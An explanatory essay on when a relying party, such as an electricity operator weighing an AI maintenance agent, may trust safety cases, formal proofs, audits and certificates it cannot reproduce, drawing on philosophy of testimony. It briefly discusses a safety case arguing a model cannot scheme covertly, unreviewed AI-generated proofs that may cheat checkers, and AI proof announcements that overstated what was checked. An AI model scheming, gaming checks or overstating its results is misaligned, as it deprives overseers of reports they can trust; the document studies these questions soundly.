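# Relying on AI Safety Results That Others Have Verified or Certified

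## What it means to rely on a safety result without repeating the work

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The aerospace, car and healthcare industries later adopted it, and since 2024 AI developers and governments have been adapting it to the most capable AI models. A safety case usually relies on other people's work, such as a mathematical proof, a set of tests or an auditor's certificate. Most of the regulators, boards, insurers and customers who base decisions on a safety case will never repeat that work, and many of them couldn't.

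A relying party is a person or body that believes or acts on a result it has not worked out itself. The verifier is whatever vouches for the result, such as a computer program, an auditor, a journal referee or an institution. Both terms are established in computer security. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes how one machine decides whether to deal with another. A verifier appraises evidence about the other machine's condition and issues a verdict, and the relying party then applies its own policy to that verdict. The document distinguishes trustworthiness, a quality of the other machine, from trust, a choice the relying party makes.

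### The safety case and the results it cites

Much of the AI literature borrows the wording of the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* entry, which calls for a case that is "compelling, comprehensible and valid". Such a case consists of claims that the developer wants the reader to accept, evidence, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. The evidence is whatever the developer has measured, observed or proved. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) adds the scope, the set of conditions under which the argument holds.

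Google DeepMind has published such a case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company claims that the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. It argues that a scheming model would need both the stealth of a very skilled human and an awareness of its own situation, and it cites Gemini 2.5 Pro's performance on test tasks as evidence that the model lacks at least one of these.

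It is easy to leave out the argument that connects a safety case's evidence to its claims. Feakins and colleagues found this gap in an AI safety case that put evidence directly under the claim that a system posed no risk of novel cyberattack. A model's failure on a hacking test supports that claim only if somebody explains why the test resembles a real attack. Without such explanations, and without hazard analysis from the start of development, a safety case can become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document used to rubber-stamp a decision. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

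Some of the evidence may come from formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a model of a system meets a specification, a precise statement of a property the model should have. ("Model" here means a mathematical description, not an AI model.) One example is Cedar, a language from Amazon Web Services (AWS) in which an organisation writes rules about who may do what, and which is now used to control what AI agents may do. In *How We Built Cedar*, Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) describe writing a compact version of Cedar's decision procedure in Lean, a programming language that comes with a program for checking formal proofs. They then proved, among other properties, that Cedar denies a request whenever any rule forbidding it applies. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a gateway that uses Cedar to allow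 or refuse each request an agent makes to an outside tool.

A separate program, written in Rust, does the refusing. The team proved nothing about the Rust code directly. They compared it with the Lean version on millions of random inputs, and tested some parts that had no Lean version. They found four bugs while writing the proofs and another 21 through testing.

A neural network verifier applies formal verification to a trained network. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) explains that, in power engineering, such a tool can certify a limit on how far a network's recommended settings could violate the grid's operating constraints.

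Mathematicians write published proofs for one another in ordinary language and symbols, and a journal or conference accepts them after referees have read them with varying care. An AI safety case can use a published theorem to infer future behaviour from test results. For instance, a theorem may give an upper limit on the true failure rate based on the number of failures in a random sample of trials, provided later cases come from the same source as the trials.

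Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a product, process or organisation meets a standard. *Conformity assessment* (2020), the ISO/IEC vocabulary, uses the word only for statements by a third party, which is independent of the supplier and has no user's interest in the thing being certified. It calls a supplier's statement about its own product a "declaration". An AI company might hold a certificate that its procedure for testing models meets a standard and still release a bad model. IAF and ISO similarly warn that ISO 9001, the quality management standard, sets requirements for how an organisation manages quality, not for its products.

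### An electricity operator and four reports

Suppose an electricity operator must decide whether to let an AI agent schedule maintenance on its grid. The agent would read data on the condition of lines and transformers, choose which equipment to take out of service and when, and send the switching commands. It could do harm by disconnecting a line while the backup line is down, or by leaving a failing transformer in service because there was no alert about it.

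The case is invented but close to reality. Wilden (2026) reports in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* that utilities already use AI to decide which maintenance comes first. An expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) presents an agent that works on a simulated grid. In one run, the agent took a line out of service, found that the voltage had risen too high at two points, lowered the generators' settings and confirmed that no violations remained.

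The main claim of the vendor's safety case is that the agent can schedule maintenance on this grid without unacceptable risk to the supply or to the crews. Four results support this claim. The first is a machine-checked proof (a proof written in a formal language, with each step checked by software) that the program screening the agent's commands blocks every command that breaks the switching rules. The second is a neural network verifier's report on the fault detector, a network that reads measurements from transformers. According to the report, for a listed set of recorded faults, no measurement error up to a given size would make the detector miss the fault. The third is a published theorem that converts the detector's record on test cases into a statistical upper limit on the rate of missed faults. The fourth is an audit certificate stating that the vendor's testing followed a recognised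 standard.

These results depend on one another more than it appears from the list. The theorem gives a sound limit only if the test data are sound, and the operator believes they are mainly because of the certificate.

The operator cannot reproduce any of the four results. It employs nobody who writes formal proofs, the vendor keeps the detector's internals secret, the theorem is too difficult for the operator's engineers, and the auditor saw confidential records that the operator cannot see.

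### Five things to do with a result

Re-deriving a result, or producing it again from its premises or raw data, takes the most work of any option. In 2024, Cedar's proofs ran to 5,714 lines for a Lean model of 1,673 lines, and a second team would need to do a similar amount of work in a language that few programmers know. Sometimes the obstacle is computation. Exact methods for verifying neural networks scale so poorly that engineers typically use them only on networks of moderate size, according to *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) describes a method that gives rigorous guarantees for small power systems but relies on empirical checks for medium-sized ones, because formal verification takes more computation as the system grows. Where re-derivation is possible, it removes the doubt that the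 original team made an error of their own or misreported what they found. It does not catch a mistake that both teams inherit, such as a specification that omits one of the switching rules.

Checking someone else's derivation can be far less work than repeating it. A computer needs about three minutes to check all the Cedar proofs and compile the models. How much checking is enough depends on how far the relying party trusts the proof's author, and the Lean reference manual describes increasingly strict checks for lower levels of trust. For everyday work among honest colleagues, the mark that the editor shows beside a proved theorem is enough. A further command lists the axioms behind the proof, which reveals any step that someone assumed instead of proving. Another tool replays the stored proof through the kernel, the small critical core of the proof checker. The strictest check is for proofs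 whose authors may be trying to cheat, and the manual includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs in this group. For these, the relying party writes its own statement of the theorem, and a tool builds the supplied proof in isolation and confirms that it proves exactly that statement.

Even the last level of checking requires trusting, among other things, Lean's logic, the kernel, and the person who wrote the statement. The manual distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means, and these checks settle only the first. They also require the vendor to hand over a derivation. The operator might get one for the proof about the screening program, but the certificate has no equivalent because nobody can replay an auditor's interviews.

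Someone reviewing the argument supposes that the cited results are correct and asks whether they support the claim. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that reviewing the Gemini case took six people about a day a week each for three months, or roughly four person-months. The reviewers had little contact with the developer. One of their objections was to the premise that severe harm requires great stealth. In 2012, a faulty software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million, without any stealth. Repeating DeepMind's tests would not have turned up that objection. However, a reviewer who works only from the argument has to take the reported test results as given.

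The operator can also check the verifier's credentials without examining the work. For a certificate, this means finding out who issued it, exactly what it covers, whether it is still in force, and whether the issuer is accredited. Accreditation is a third party's formal statement that a certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of assessment. An employee could probably do these checks in a day. They rule out a certifier that is a sham, generally incompetent, or controlled by the vendor, but they don't show whether a competent and honest certifier made a mistake in this case.

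Lastly, the operator can simply accept the result. This takes no effort at the time and removes no doubt, but it is not always careless. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that decision-makers keep a register of what they do not understand, and judge separately how well they understand each item and whether the decision depends on understanding it. If the operator's engineers are going to inspect every transformer by hand, little depends on the fault detector, and the verifier's report can go unexamined. If the detector will replace the inspections, the decision-maker must close that gap in understanding, defer to someone for stated reasons, or decline to decide.

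Barrett and colleagues call this "warranted deference". The decision-maker cannot reconstruct a part of the case, but knows what role it plays and can give defensible grounds for trusting the people who produced it. They contrast this with "direct grasp", where the decision-maker could explain and defend that part unaided. The distinction is useful because the relying party must write down where its own understanding stops. How well the method works in practice is unknown. Barrett and colleagues tried it on a fictional robotics company that was considering an AI coding agent, and they devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding but have not yet given them to anyone.

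A more expensive check does not necessarily give stronger grounds for relying on a result. An operator that paid to re-derive the theorem would have excellent grounds for believing it, but no new reason to think it applies to transformers on this grid. Spending a week on the argument might do more to justify relying on the result.

### Believing a result and acting on it

For each of the four results, the operator must decide whether it may believe the result and whether it may act on it. Whether it may believe the result depends on the reasons for thinking the result true, which for a relying party are largely reasons for thinking the verifier reliable. Philosophers disagree about how good such second-hand reasons can be. Whether the operator may act also depends on what happens if the result is false, what else the operator could do, and whether the result answers the question the operator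 actually faces.

The two answers can differ. The operator might be justified in believing the proof about the screening program and still be wrong to switch the agent on, because the switching rules in the specification describe the grid before a new substation opened. It might also be right to run the agent for a month despite doubting the audit certificate, if an engineer approves every command, since a mistake would then do little harm and the operator would learn from the trial. Birkholz and colleagues build the same separation into their design, with one policy for how the verifier appraises the evidence and another for what the relying party does with the verdict. One of their use cases is power-grid equipment that accepts commands only from devices that have passed such an appraisal.

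Barrett and colleagues point out that someone can understand the system, the safety argument and the consequences of a decision, and still go wrong by framing the choice badly. Here, the vendor has framed the choice as whether to accept or reject the agent. The operator could instead let the agent draft schedules and leave the switching to its own staff, and it would then rely much less on the proof about the screening program.

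The operator also remains responsible after a verifier has vouched for a result. Under the ISO/IEC vocabulary, a statement that something meets a standard is not in itself a contractual or legal guarantee. If the agent cuts off a town, the certificate alone gives the operator no claim against anyone.

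## Can a person be justified in believing a result they have not worked through?

Philosophers usually understand a good reason for believing something as evidence that it is true. The electricity operator has no such evidence for the theorem in the vendor's safety case, because its engineers cannot follow the proof. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argued that someone in this position can still be justified, and philosophers still argue about his paper. It opens by listing things he believed without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his carburettor kept making his car stall.

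### Hardwig's argument

The argument concerns an expert A, a layperson B, and a claim p that evidence can settle:

1. A has evidence for p, and so has good reasons to believe it.
2. B does not have this evidence.
3. B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p.
4. Anyone with good reasons to believe that somebody else has good reasons to believe p has good reasons to believe p.
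5. Therefore B has good reasons to believe p.

B's reasons in step 3 are about A. B may know, for instance, that A has carried out the long, systematic inquiry that p requires. Hardwig thinks the conclusion holds even if B could never carry out that inquiry, cannot judge how well A did it, and would not understand A's reasons if A explained them.

He defends step 4 mainly by pointing to the consequences of rejecting it. In a complex society, people collectively know far more that bears on any one belief than a single person could learn. If B's belief is irrational, so are a great many of everyone's beliefs, and they become less rational as the society learns more. That seems absurd, but it only shows that we need step 4 to be true, not how A's reasons can make B's belief rational.

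*Believing on Trust* (Kappel 2014) shows that the corresponding principle about knowledge needs hardly any defence. If B knows that A knows p, B can infer p, since nobody can know something false. The principle about good reasons is less simple, because A can have good reasons for a false claim, but Kappel expects many plausible theories of justification to support step 4 too. The difficulty is then in step 3. Kappel thinks that members of a large research project often lack good evidence that their colleagues did their parts properly.

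Hardwig's own example is an article with 99 authors on charmed particles, which are short-lived subatomic particles. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and the team then went through more than two million pictures to isolate 47 events. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. Hardwig thought that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the team as a whole knows the result, and he left the choice to the reader. The second option is awkward for a regulator, who is not on the team and still has to decide what to believe.

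B can check on A by asking another expert, C, but then B also needs good reasons to think C can judge A's work. Hardwig says this extends B's dependence on experts and does not end it. He also says a sound chain of reliance must end with someone who has the evidence. B usually can't see whether it does. The operator might find that the auditor took the vendor's word for the test data, and that the vendor took a contractor's. If the contractor never ran the tests, all three have vouched for a result that nobody has any evidence for.

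Hardwig argues that being rational sometimes means refusing to think for oneself. Kant made thinking for oneself a basic rule for avoiding error, but Hardwig replies that anyone who followed the rule on every subject would have crude and untested beliefs. In his view, even a layperson who picks a lesser expert by mistake gets a better opinion than their own. A layperson's objection may be devastating, but only someone with the expert's training can tell whether it is. Hardwig makes an exception where the layperson can show that the expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. If the best experts disagree, he thinks the layperson should suspend belief, or admit that any choice between them has no rational basis.

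### Whether the expert's word is evidence

Hardwig argued that B's reasons for believing A are evidence only that A knows what A is talking about, not that p is true. He held that the case for p is no stronger after B learns of A's evidence than it was before. If another expert has evidence against p, only A's evidence, and not B's reasons for believing A, counts against that expert's evidence.

Both points are right about the whole body of evidence, but B doesn't have the whole body of evidence. In the ordinary probabilistic sense, a fact is evidence for a claim if it makes the claim more likely given what a person already knows. Suppose the operator thinks the vendor's claim about the fault detector is as likely to be true as false. It then learns that a verifier has passed the claim, and it has reason to think that this verifier passes 99% of true claims of this kind and 5% of false ones.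 By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the claim is true becomes

(0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.95.

So the verifier's word is strong evidence for the operator, but it would add nothing for somebody who already had all the verifier's evidence and could assess it perfectly. This matters when a safety case presents a proof and cites an expert's endorsement of the same proof as further support. A reader who treats the two as independent reasons counts some of the evidence twice.

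Hardwig did not think much depended on the word "evidence". The rest of his argument requires only that B's reasons depend on A's. So if A later finds a mistake and withdraws the result, B should lose that justification too, but B may never hear about the withdrawal.

### What a chain of experts loses

In "Content Preservation" (1993), the philosopher Tyler Burge compared accepting what someone says with remembering an earlier step in a long deduction. The memory only keeps the earlier conclusion available and is not itself a premise. In *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*, Malmgren quotes Burge's term for this, a "purely preservative" process, which adds no force to a justification and forms no part of it. According to *Is verbal communication a purely preservative process?*, Burge holds that the force of the justification does not depend on how reliable the process is. The justification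 for believing a theorem would then not weaken as one honest person passed it to the next.

Someone who relies on a result must also consider how reliable the chain behind it is. If each link has a 95% chance of being sound, given that the earlier links are, then a five-link chain has a 0.95⁵, or 77%, chance of being sound throughout. This is the probability that the operator's belief traces back to real evidence in the way the operator supposes. It is not the probability that the claim is true, because the claim may be true even if a link fails. Burge may be right that the justification all comes from the mathematician at the far end, but the operator still has less of it than the mathematician's colleague.

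A second chain can make up for some of the loss if it doesn't run through the same people. Ten engineers who all rely on the same auditor's summary provide no more evidence than one.

When a result is passed from person to person, the people who receive it can also end up unable to answer questions about it. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, describes an oncologist, Matilda, whose patient's test results arrive on her day off. A competent colleague reads them and has time to tell her only that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer. Matilda passes this on to the patient. Lackey accepts that Matilda may know the diagnosis, but thinks she should not flatly assert it, because an expert who asserts something must be able to respond to questions about it, and Matilda can't. The same problem arises when an engineer who has heard only that the proof passed tells a board that the command-screening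 program "has been proved safe". The board may have a true belief from a reliable source, but nobody in the room can say which switching rules the proof covers.

### Positive reasons or default trust

Step 3 of Hardwig's argument requires B to have good reasons to believe something about A. Philosophers disagree about whether believing what someone says always requires such reasons. Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, introduces the dispute with a stranger who says she grew up in Spokane. The listener has no particular evidence about whether she is trustworthy. Reductionists, who follow David Hume, say the listener should not believe her without independent reasons to think her sincere and competent. Non-reductionists, who follow Thomas Reid, say the listener may take her word unless there are stronger reasons not to.

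Burge sided with Reid and tried to derive this permission from the nature of reason. He argued that an intelligible statement is a sign that a rational being produced it, and that rational beings tend to have true beliefs, so an intelligible statement is, other things being equal, a sign of truth. One objection is that lying can be rational. Burge answered that one function of reason is to present the truth regardless of anyone's private interests, and that a liar's reason works against this function. Listeners may therefore presume that a speaker is sincere until they have a special reason to suspect otherwise.

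Graham accepts the permission but not Burge's derivation of it. Something can have a function and usually fail to perform it. A rabbit's mechanism for detecting danger may give more false alarms than true ones and still keep the rabbit alive. Even if reason has the function of presenting truth to others, it would not follow that rational speakers usually tell the truth. *The Ad Verecundiam Fallacy And Appeals To Expert Testimony* (2006) objects instead that Burge's theory gives no adequate way to tell a legitimate appeal to authority from a fallacious one.

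Burge's qualification about special reasons matters a great deal for safety claims. A company that wants to sell an AI agent has an interest in the operator believing it is safe. That interest is a special reason for doubt, so the operator has to look for positive grounds to believe the company's claims, whichever side is right about trusting strangers.

Reductionists also have a problem, because the positive grounds they require usually come from other people. The operator trusts the auditor because of an accreditation register, a reference from another customer and perhaps an article in the trade press, but it observed none of the underlying facts itself. It is sensible to require some reasons that are specific to this verifier and come from sources that do not all depend on the verifier, but nobody could trace all of their reasons back to their own observations.

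Kappel takes a position in between. On his account, trust is a disposition to accept what a source says, and it need not rest on any belief about the source. Such trust can give a person knowledge if the source is trustworthy and the trust is both discriminating and sensitive to defeaters. Trust is discriminating if it tends to pick out trustworthy sources. Defeaters are specific doubts that, if correct, would undermine a claim or the argument for it. The person need not do the discriminating, because a well-run society can sort good sources from bad ones even if most people don't know how it does so.

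This describes ordinary customers quite well, since someone who plugs in a certified kettle has probably never thought about the certifier. It suits regulators less well, because they have to defend their decisions to others. Barrett and colleagues' "warranted deference" requires the decision-maker to have grounds it can state, and a disposition that happens to be reliable doesn't supply any.

### Replacing one's own judgment or weighing it

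Sometimes an expert's report conflicts with an opinion the relying party already holds. Linda Zagzebski, adapting Joseph Raz's theory of political authority, holds that an expert's judgment should replace the layperson's own reasons. Philosophers call this preemption. For example, a driver who accepts the authority of traffic law does not weigh a red light against being late. The driver still knows they are late but doesn't treat it as a reason to keep driving.

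Lackey sets out Raz's argument for deferring to someone more reliable. Suppose B is wrong more often than A on some subject, and B forms an independent opinion each time and then leans towards A's. In the cases where B then agrees with A, B's rate of mistakes falls to A's. In the cases where B still disagrees, it stays at B's higher rate. B can do as well as A only by deferring every time. Zagzebski adds an experiment in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and the subject must predict the next colour. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People choose green about 75% of the time, so they are right only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²).

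Lackey replies that B could get the same score without setting any reasons aside, by giving A's word so much weight that it always outweighs B's own reasons. B could do better still by following A except when B is certain that A is wrong. In Zagzebski's own example, a doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life, and Zagzebski says the patient may stop regarding the doctor as an authority. Lackey points out that the patient can only reach that conclusion by weighing the advice against what they already know about pills. Lackey would have people treat experts as advisers, as jurors do when they hear expert witnesses for both sides.

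Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* gives probably the best argument for replacement. If B adds B's own reasons to A's judgment, B will end up at least slightly more or less confident than A. But A has already considered those reasons and is better at assessing them, so the difference is most likely a mistake. Grundmann compares this to learning that some red-looking objects are under a red lamp, so their appearance no longer indicates their colour.

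Grundmann does not think that a layperson can reject an expert's claim just because it seems obviously false. A beginner in logic may be sure that an argument is invalid when the instructor correctly says it is valid. Lackey's policy of following the expert unless one is certain the expert is wrong has the same weakness, since it helps only people whose certainty is reliable. Grundmann does let laypeople use reasons from outside the expert's field, including what other experts in the field think.

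Grundmann's argument also has conditions, and for safety cases they matter more than its conclusion. B must have no reason to think that B has relevant evidence A lacks, that A's judgment rests on considerations outside A's field, or that the same evidence would support more than one rational answer. The first condition often fails. If the operator knows about a new substation and the person who wrote the specification didn't, Grundmann agrees that this knowledge keeps its full weight. Hicks (2023), in *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy*, objects that Grundmann's framing of expertise makes such cases easy to forget. During the AIDS crisis, people in the affected communities often knew things about living with the disease that public health authorities did not. Maintenance crews may likewise know things that the vendor's experts do not.

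The remaining dispute is about opinions such as an engineer's hunch that the theorem's limit on missed faults looks too good to be true. The theorem's author has surely thought harder about this than the engineer has. Grundmann would have the engineer ignore the hunch, and Lackey would give it a little weight. Hardwig's advice to take the objection to an expert seems better than either, because it may reveal a real mistake and doesn't require the engineer to judge the answer alone. Grundmann's proposal is also hard to apply in practice, because it asks B to match A's level of confidence and many verifiers report only a pass or a fail.

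### When the expert may gain by misleading

The discussion so far has assumed that the expert is honest. In *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, Guerrero thinks philosophers have concentrated on cases like asking a stranger for directions and have neglected a much more common kind, which he calls strategic expertise. In these cases, one party knows much less than the other because the other is an expert, and both are aware of this. The expert's interests also differ from the layperson's enough to give the layperson some reason for distrust. Doctors explaining why an operation went wrong are in this position, and so are manufacturers describing their products. An AI developer presenting a safety case also fits this description.

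The most serious objection to Hardwig's argument as a guide for relying parties is that it does not address whether A says what A believes. A's good reasons for believing p don't help B if A says something else. Expertise can make this problem worse, because an ordinary listener can often tell that a stranger's story is implausible, but a layperson has little independent sense of what is plausible in a technical field.

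Guerrero argues that even an honest expert cannot pass on knowledge in such a setting just by asserting it. He relies on a widely held condition on knowledge, that a person knows something only if they could not easily have been wrong in a similar case. A customer who trusts an honest vendor's claim could easily have heard the same claim from a dishonest vendor with a worse product, and would have believed it too. Some versions of the condition would still credit the customer with knowledge if the vendor is honest, but Guerrero doubts them. Even if they are right, they offer little reassurance to an operator that cannot tell whether its vendor is honest.

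The earlier calculation shows how much sincerity matters. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the verifier would pass the claim whether or not it was true, because the vendor is paying or because the verifier wants more work. The verifier now passes a false claim 24% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05), and the operator's confidence after a pass falls from 95% to about 81%. Even if the verifier never made an honest mistake, that confidence would rise only to 83%. To be more confident than that, the operator needs a reason to think the verifier is sincere, and evidence of its skill doesn't provide one.

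Guerrero notes that an expert can mislead someone without saying anything false, by choosing which truths to tell. A safety case could contain only true sentences and still mislead if the vendor commissioned five analyses of its fault detector and included only the most flattering one.

Hardwig's exception for biased experts is one reply. He says that bias matters more to laypeople than to an expert's peers, who can test the argument themselves. But the exception only allows the layperson to withhold belief. To form a justified belief, the layperson must find another expert, and in some fields all the experts have similar interests. For the same reason, the layperson often learns nothing new from a declaration of interests. Everyone already knows that the vendor wants to sell. Agreement among experts helps more, if they don't all stand to gain from the same answer.

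The danger is greatest for anyone who lets an expert's judgment replace their own. *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* raises this objection against the replacement view. Hexsel answers that a more limited version of the view does not leave laypeople defenseless against predatory experts. Grundmann's exception for reasons from outside the field also helps, since who pays the verifier is not a mathematical question, but it helps only people who have found out who pays.

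Guerrero argues that the remedy must come mostly from institutions. One option is to give the expert a stake in being right. At the end of 1999, when people feared that computers would fail at the change of date, the officials responsible for preparing China Southern Airlines' systems were to be in the air at midnight. This works when outsiders can see whether the expert succeeded. It works less well for AI, because the worst failures may be rare or come years later, and the vendor may not be able to pay for the damage. A badly chosen target can also backfire, as when companies tie executives' pay to the share price and some executives commit fraud to raise it.

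Guerrero also proposes a public database of experts, with their qualifications and their records of success and honesty, from which courts or legislatures could choose at random. Random choice would stop an interested party from picking the expert most likely to agree with it. If the operator or a regulator drew the auditor's name from such a list, the vendor would have less influence over the result, though it could still influence what the auditor got to see. Guerrero admits that the database would help less in a field where everyone shares the same bias, and he leaves open who would pay for it and keep it trustworthy. How a layperson should interpret such records is a separate problem, as are auditors' incentives.

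A third option is to make the expert's sincerity irrelevant. If the vendor supplies a formal proof and every step is checked by a program that the operator has good reason to rely on, a dishonest author is no more able than an honest one to get an invalid proof accepted. Lean's strictest check is meant for this situation. However, checking the proof does not stop the vendor from choosing which theorem to prove.

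### Trust and reliance

People say they "trust" a proof checker, an auditor or a company, using one word for attitudes that philosophers separate. Annette Baier drew the best-known distinction, between trust and reliance, in "Trust and Antitrust" (1986). To trust someone, in Baier's sense, is to count on their goodwill, which makes betrayal possible. People who set their clocks by Kant's daily walk only relied on him, so if he had overslept, they would have been disappointed but not betrayed.

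Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, distinguishes trust from reliance differently. Someone who trusts a scientist's report assumes that the scientist has good reasons for it. Someone who merely relies on the report assumes that the scientist can give well-founded reports and is trying to. For example, a baseball manager relies on hitters who miss more often than they hit, and a lost hiker may follow directions from a person who isn't sure of them, then ask again at the next opportunity. Machery thinks science could run on reliance alone, and that reliance is justified when it is based on genuine signs of competence and good intentions. He cites a senior scientist who stopped reviewing a junior colleague's original data after some exciting results, and later discovered that the colleague had invented them.

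Reliance in Machery's sense justifies only thinking that a result might be true, and acting on that basis while continuing to check, as the hiker does. That would be enough for a month's trial with an engineer approving every command, but not for replacing the transformer inspections with the fault detector, because that decision makes sense only if the verifier's report is correct.

On either account, people can hold both attitudes toward a human auditor. Auditors have competence and intentions, and an auditor who signs without looking has betrayed the people who depended on the signature. Hicks, drawing on feminist work on trust, adds that trustworthiness requires responsiveness as well as competence. Hicks says the health authorities that the activist group ACT-UP confronted during the AIDS crisis were fully competent but not trustworthy, because they did not respond to the group's concerns.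 An auditor might likewise measure everything the standard requires and ignore the line crews' worries.

Companies are a harder case. Machery allows that people can trust a collective, such as a university or the US Senate, and customers do feel betrayed by companies. But a company's goodwill depends on who runs it, and it can change quickly under new owners or after a bad year. A relying party has better reason to rely on the company's legal duties and on what the company stands to lose than on its goodwill, because it can check these and they are likely to outlast the present managers.

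A program has no goodwill, so it cannot be trustworthy in Baier's sense. It also does not try to do anything, so even Machery's definition of reliance doesn't strictly fit it. The operator can still count on a program to work as its designers intended if the operator has good reasons to think that it does. Some of those reasons will concern the designers, who can be careless or dishonest.

Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, ask what people can learn from programs in mathematics, where proof is supposed to give knowledge that does not depend on observation. They agree with Burge that a program can provide such knowledge if it simply automates reasoning that humans do. Nobody can see whether modern AI models reason in this way, so Duede and Davey propose attaching a proof checker that automates the way humans check proofs. The user then does not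 need to know how the AI model found the proof or whether it is good at mathematics.

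## What a machine-checked proof gives a person who cannot follow it

Duede and Davey's proposal helps only a user who has some reason to trust the proof checker. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued since the 1970s about whether someone who can't follow a proof can have such a reason.

### The dispute over computer proofs

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They reduced the problem to well over a thousand arrangements of regions and had a computer check each one. The computation was far too long for anyone to repeat by hand.

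In "The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance" (1979), Thomas Tymoczko argued that Appel and Haken's computer-assisted proof changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. Until then, a mathematician could survey a proof, meaning read it from beginning to end and take it in. People believe the four-color theorem partly because a computer ran for a long time and produced a certain output, which Tymoczko counted as the result of an experiment. He concluded that if the theorem is known at all, some mathematical knowledge is empirical. He compared the computer to Simon, an imaginary Martian mathematician so gifted that nobody can follow his work. Because Simon has never made a known mistake, people begin to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko thought appealing to a computer had the same form, though people have better evidence about how computers work.

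This matters less to the electricity operator than to a mathematician, because the operator's belief in the vendor's theorem had to depend on evidence about someone or something else anyway.

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made an objection that affects the operator more directly. In "Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (1979), they argued that a proof earns belief because mathematicians read it, explain it to each other, use it in other work and find its mistakes. Proofs that a program is correct are long and dull, so nobody does this for them. They wrote that such a proof cannot gain credibility gradually, and that people must either reject it or believe it "blindly as a pure act of faith" (quoted in Pollack, *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, 1997).

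Konstantine Arkoudas and Selmer Bringsjord answered Tymoczko in "Computers, Justification, and Mathematical Knowledge" (2007) by separating the search for a proof from the checking of it. The search may use any amount of complicated software, and nobody needs to believe that the software is correct if it produces a proof certificate, a record that a small fixed program can check without repeating the search. Similarly, finding the factors of a huge number can take months, but multiplying them to confirm the answer takes a moment. Arkoudas and Bringsjord cited a 2005 proof of the four-colour theorem that a proof assistant had checked in full, so a reader can ignore whatever programs helped to find it.

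Their reply greatly reduces the amount of software a reader has to believe in, but the reader still needs grounds for believing the checker.

### Pollack's two questions

Pollack thinks belief has to come from a personal experience of understanding, which nobody can have with a formal proof too long to read. He suggests that the reader try to understand the program that checks the proof instead, and he divides the problem into two questions.

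*Is it a theorem?* A machine can check whether the file contains a derivation in which every step follows by a rule of the stated logic.

The question *What theorem is it?* is about whether the final formula means what the author says it means. No machine can settle this, because one side of the comparison is in ordinary language. Violeta Hernández made much the same distinction on Lean Zulip (2025), a forum for Lean users, between proofs that exploit the compiler and proofs of the wrong statement.

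Pollack's example was an imaginary machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Such a proof now exists. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how its model Claude wrote one in about eleven days in August 2026, using only Lean's three standard axioms and leaving no gaps. On Pollack's account, a person who has reason to believe the checker can skip all the intermediate results and read only:

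1. the formal statement of the theorem;
2. every definition that the statement uses, and every definition that those definitions use;
3. any assumptions that the proof leaves unproved, including its axioms.

For Fermat's Last Theorem this list is short, since the statement uses only whole numbers, addition and powers. The vendor's theorem about its command-screening program would take more work. Suppose the theorem is that for every grid state *g* and command *c*, if the program allows *c* in *g*, then *c* breaks no switching rule. "Breaks no switching rule" depends on a separate definition for each rule, and "grid state" depends on a description of lines, breakers and transformers. If that description cannot represent a line that is already out of service, the theorem does not cover the most dangerous commands. Assuming that every sensor reading is correct would narrow the theorem further.

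Pollack adds that the reader depends on the software that displays the statement. A checker works on an internal form of the formula, while a person reads text. If the translation between the two is misleading, the checker's answer is useless to the reader. This is one reason Lean's strictest check has the relying party write their own copy of the statement.

*From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) divides the work as Pollack recommends. An AI assistant helped write the Lean code, and the human authors reviewed the formal statements and compared them with their original results. Others have relied more on machines. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same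 AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Lean proof covers a weaker theorem than the one it announced. Anthropic's paper acknowledges that its Lean proof was compared with the printed one by AI models, "not a mechanical check". Someone who heard only that Lean had verified the results could easily have believed that it had checked everything announced.

### How a kernel checks a proof

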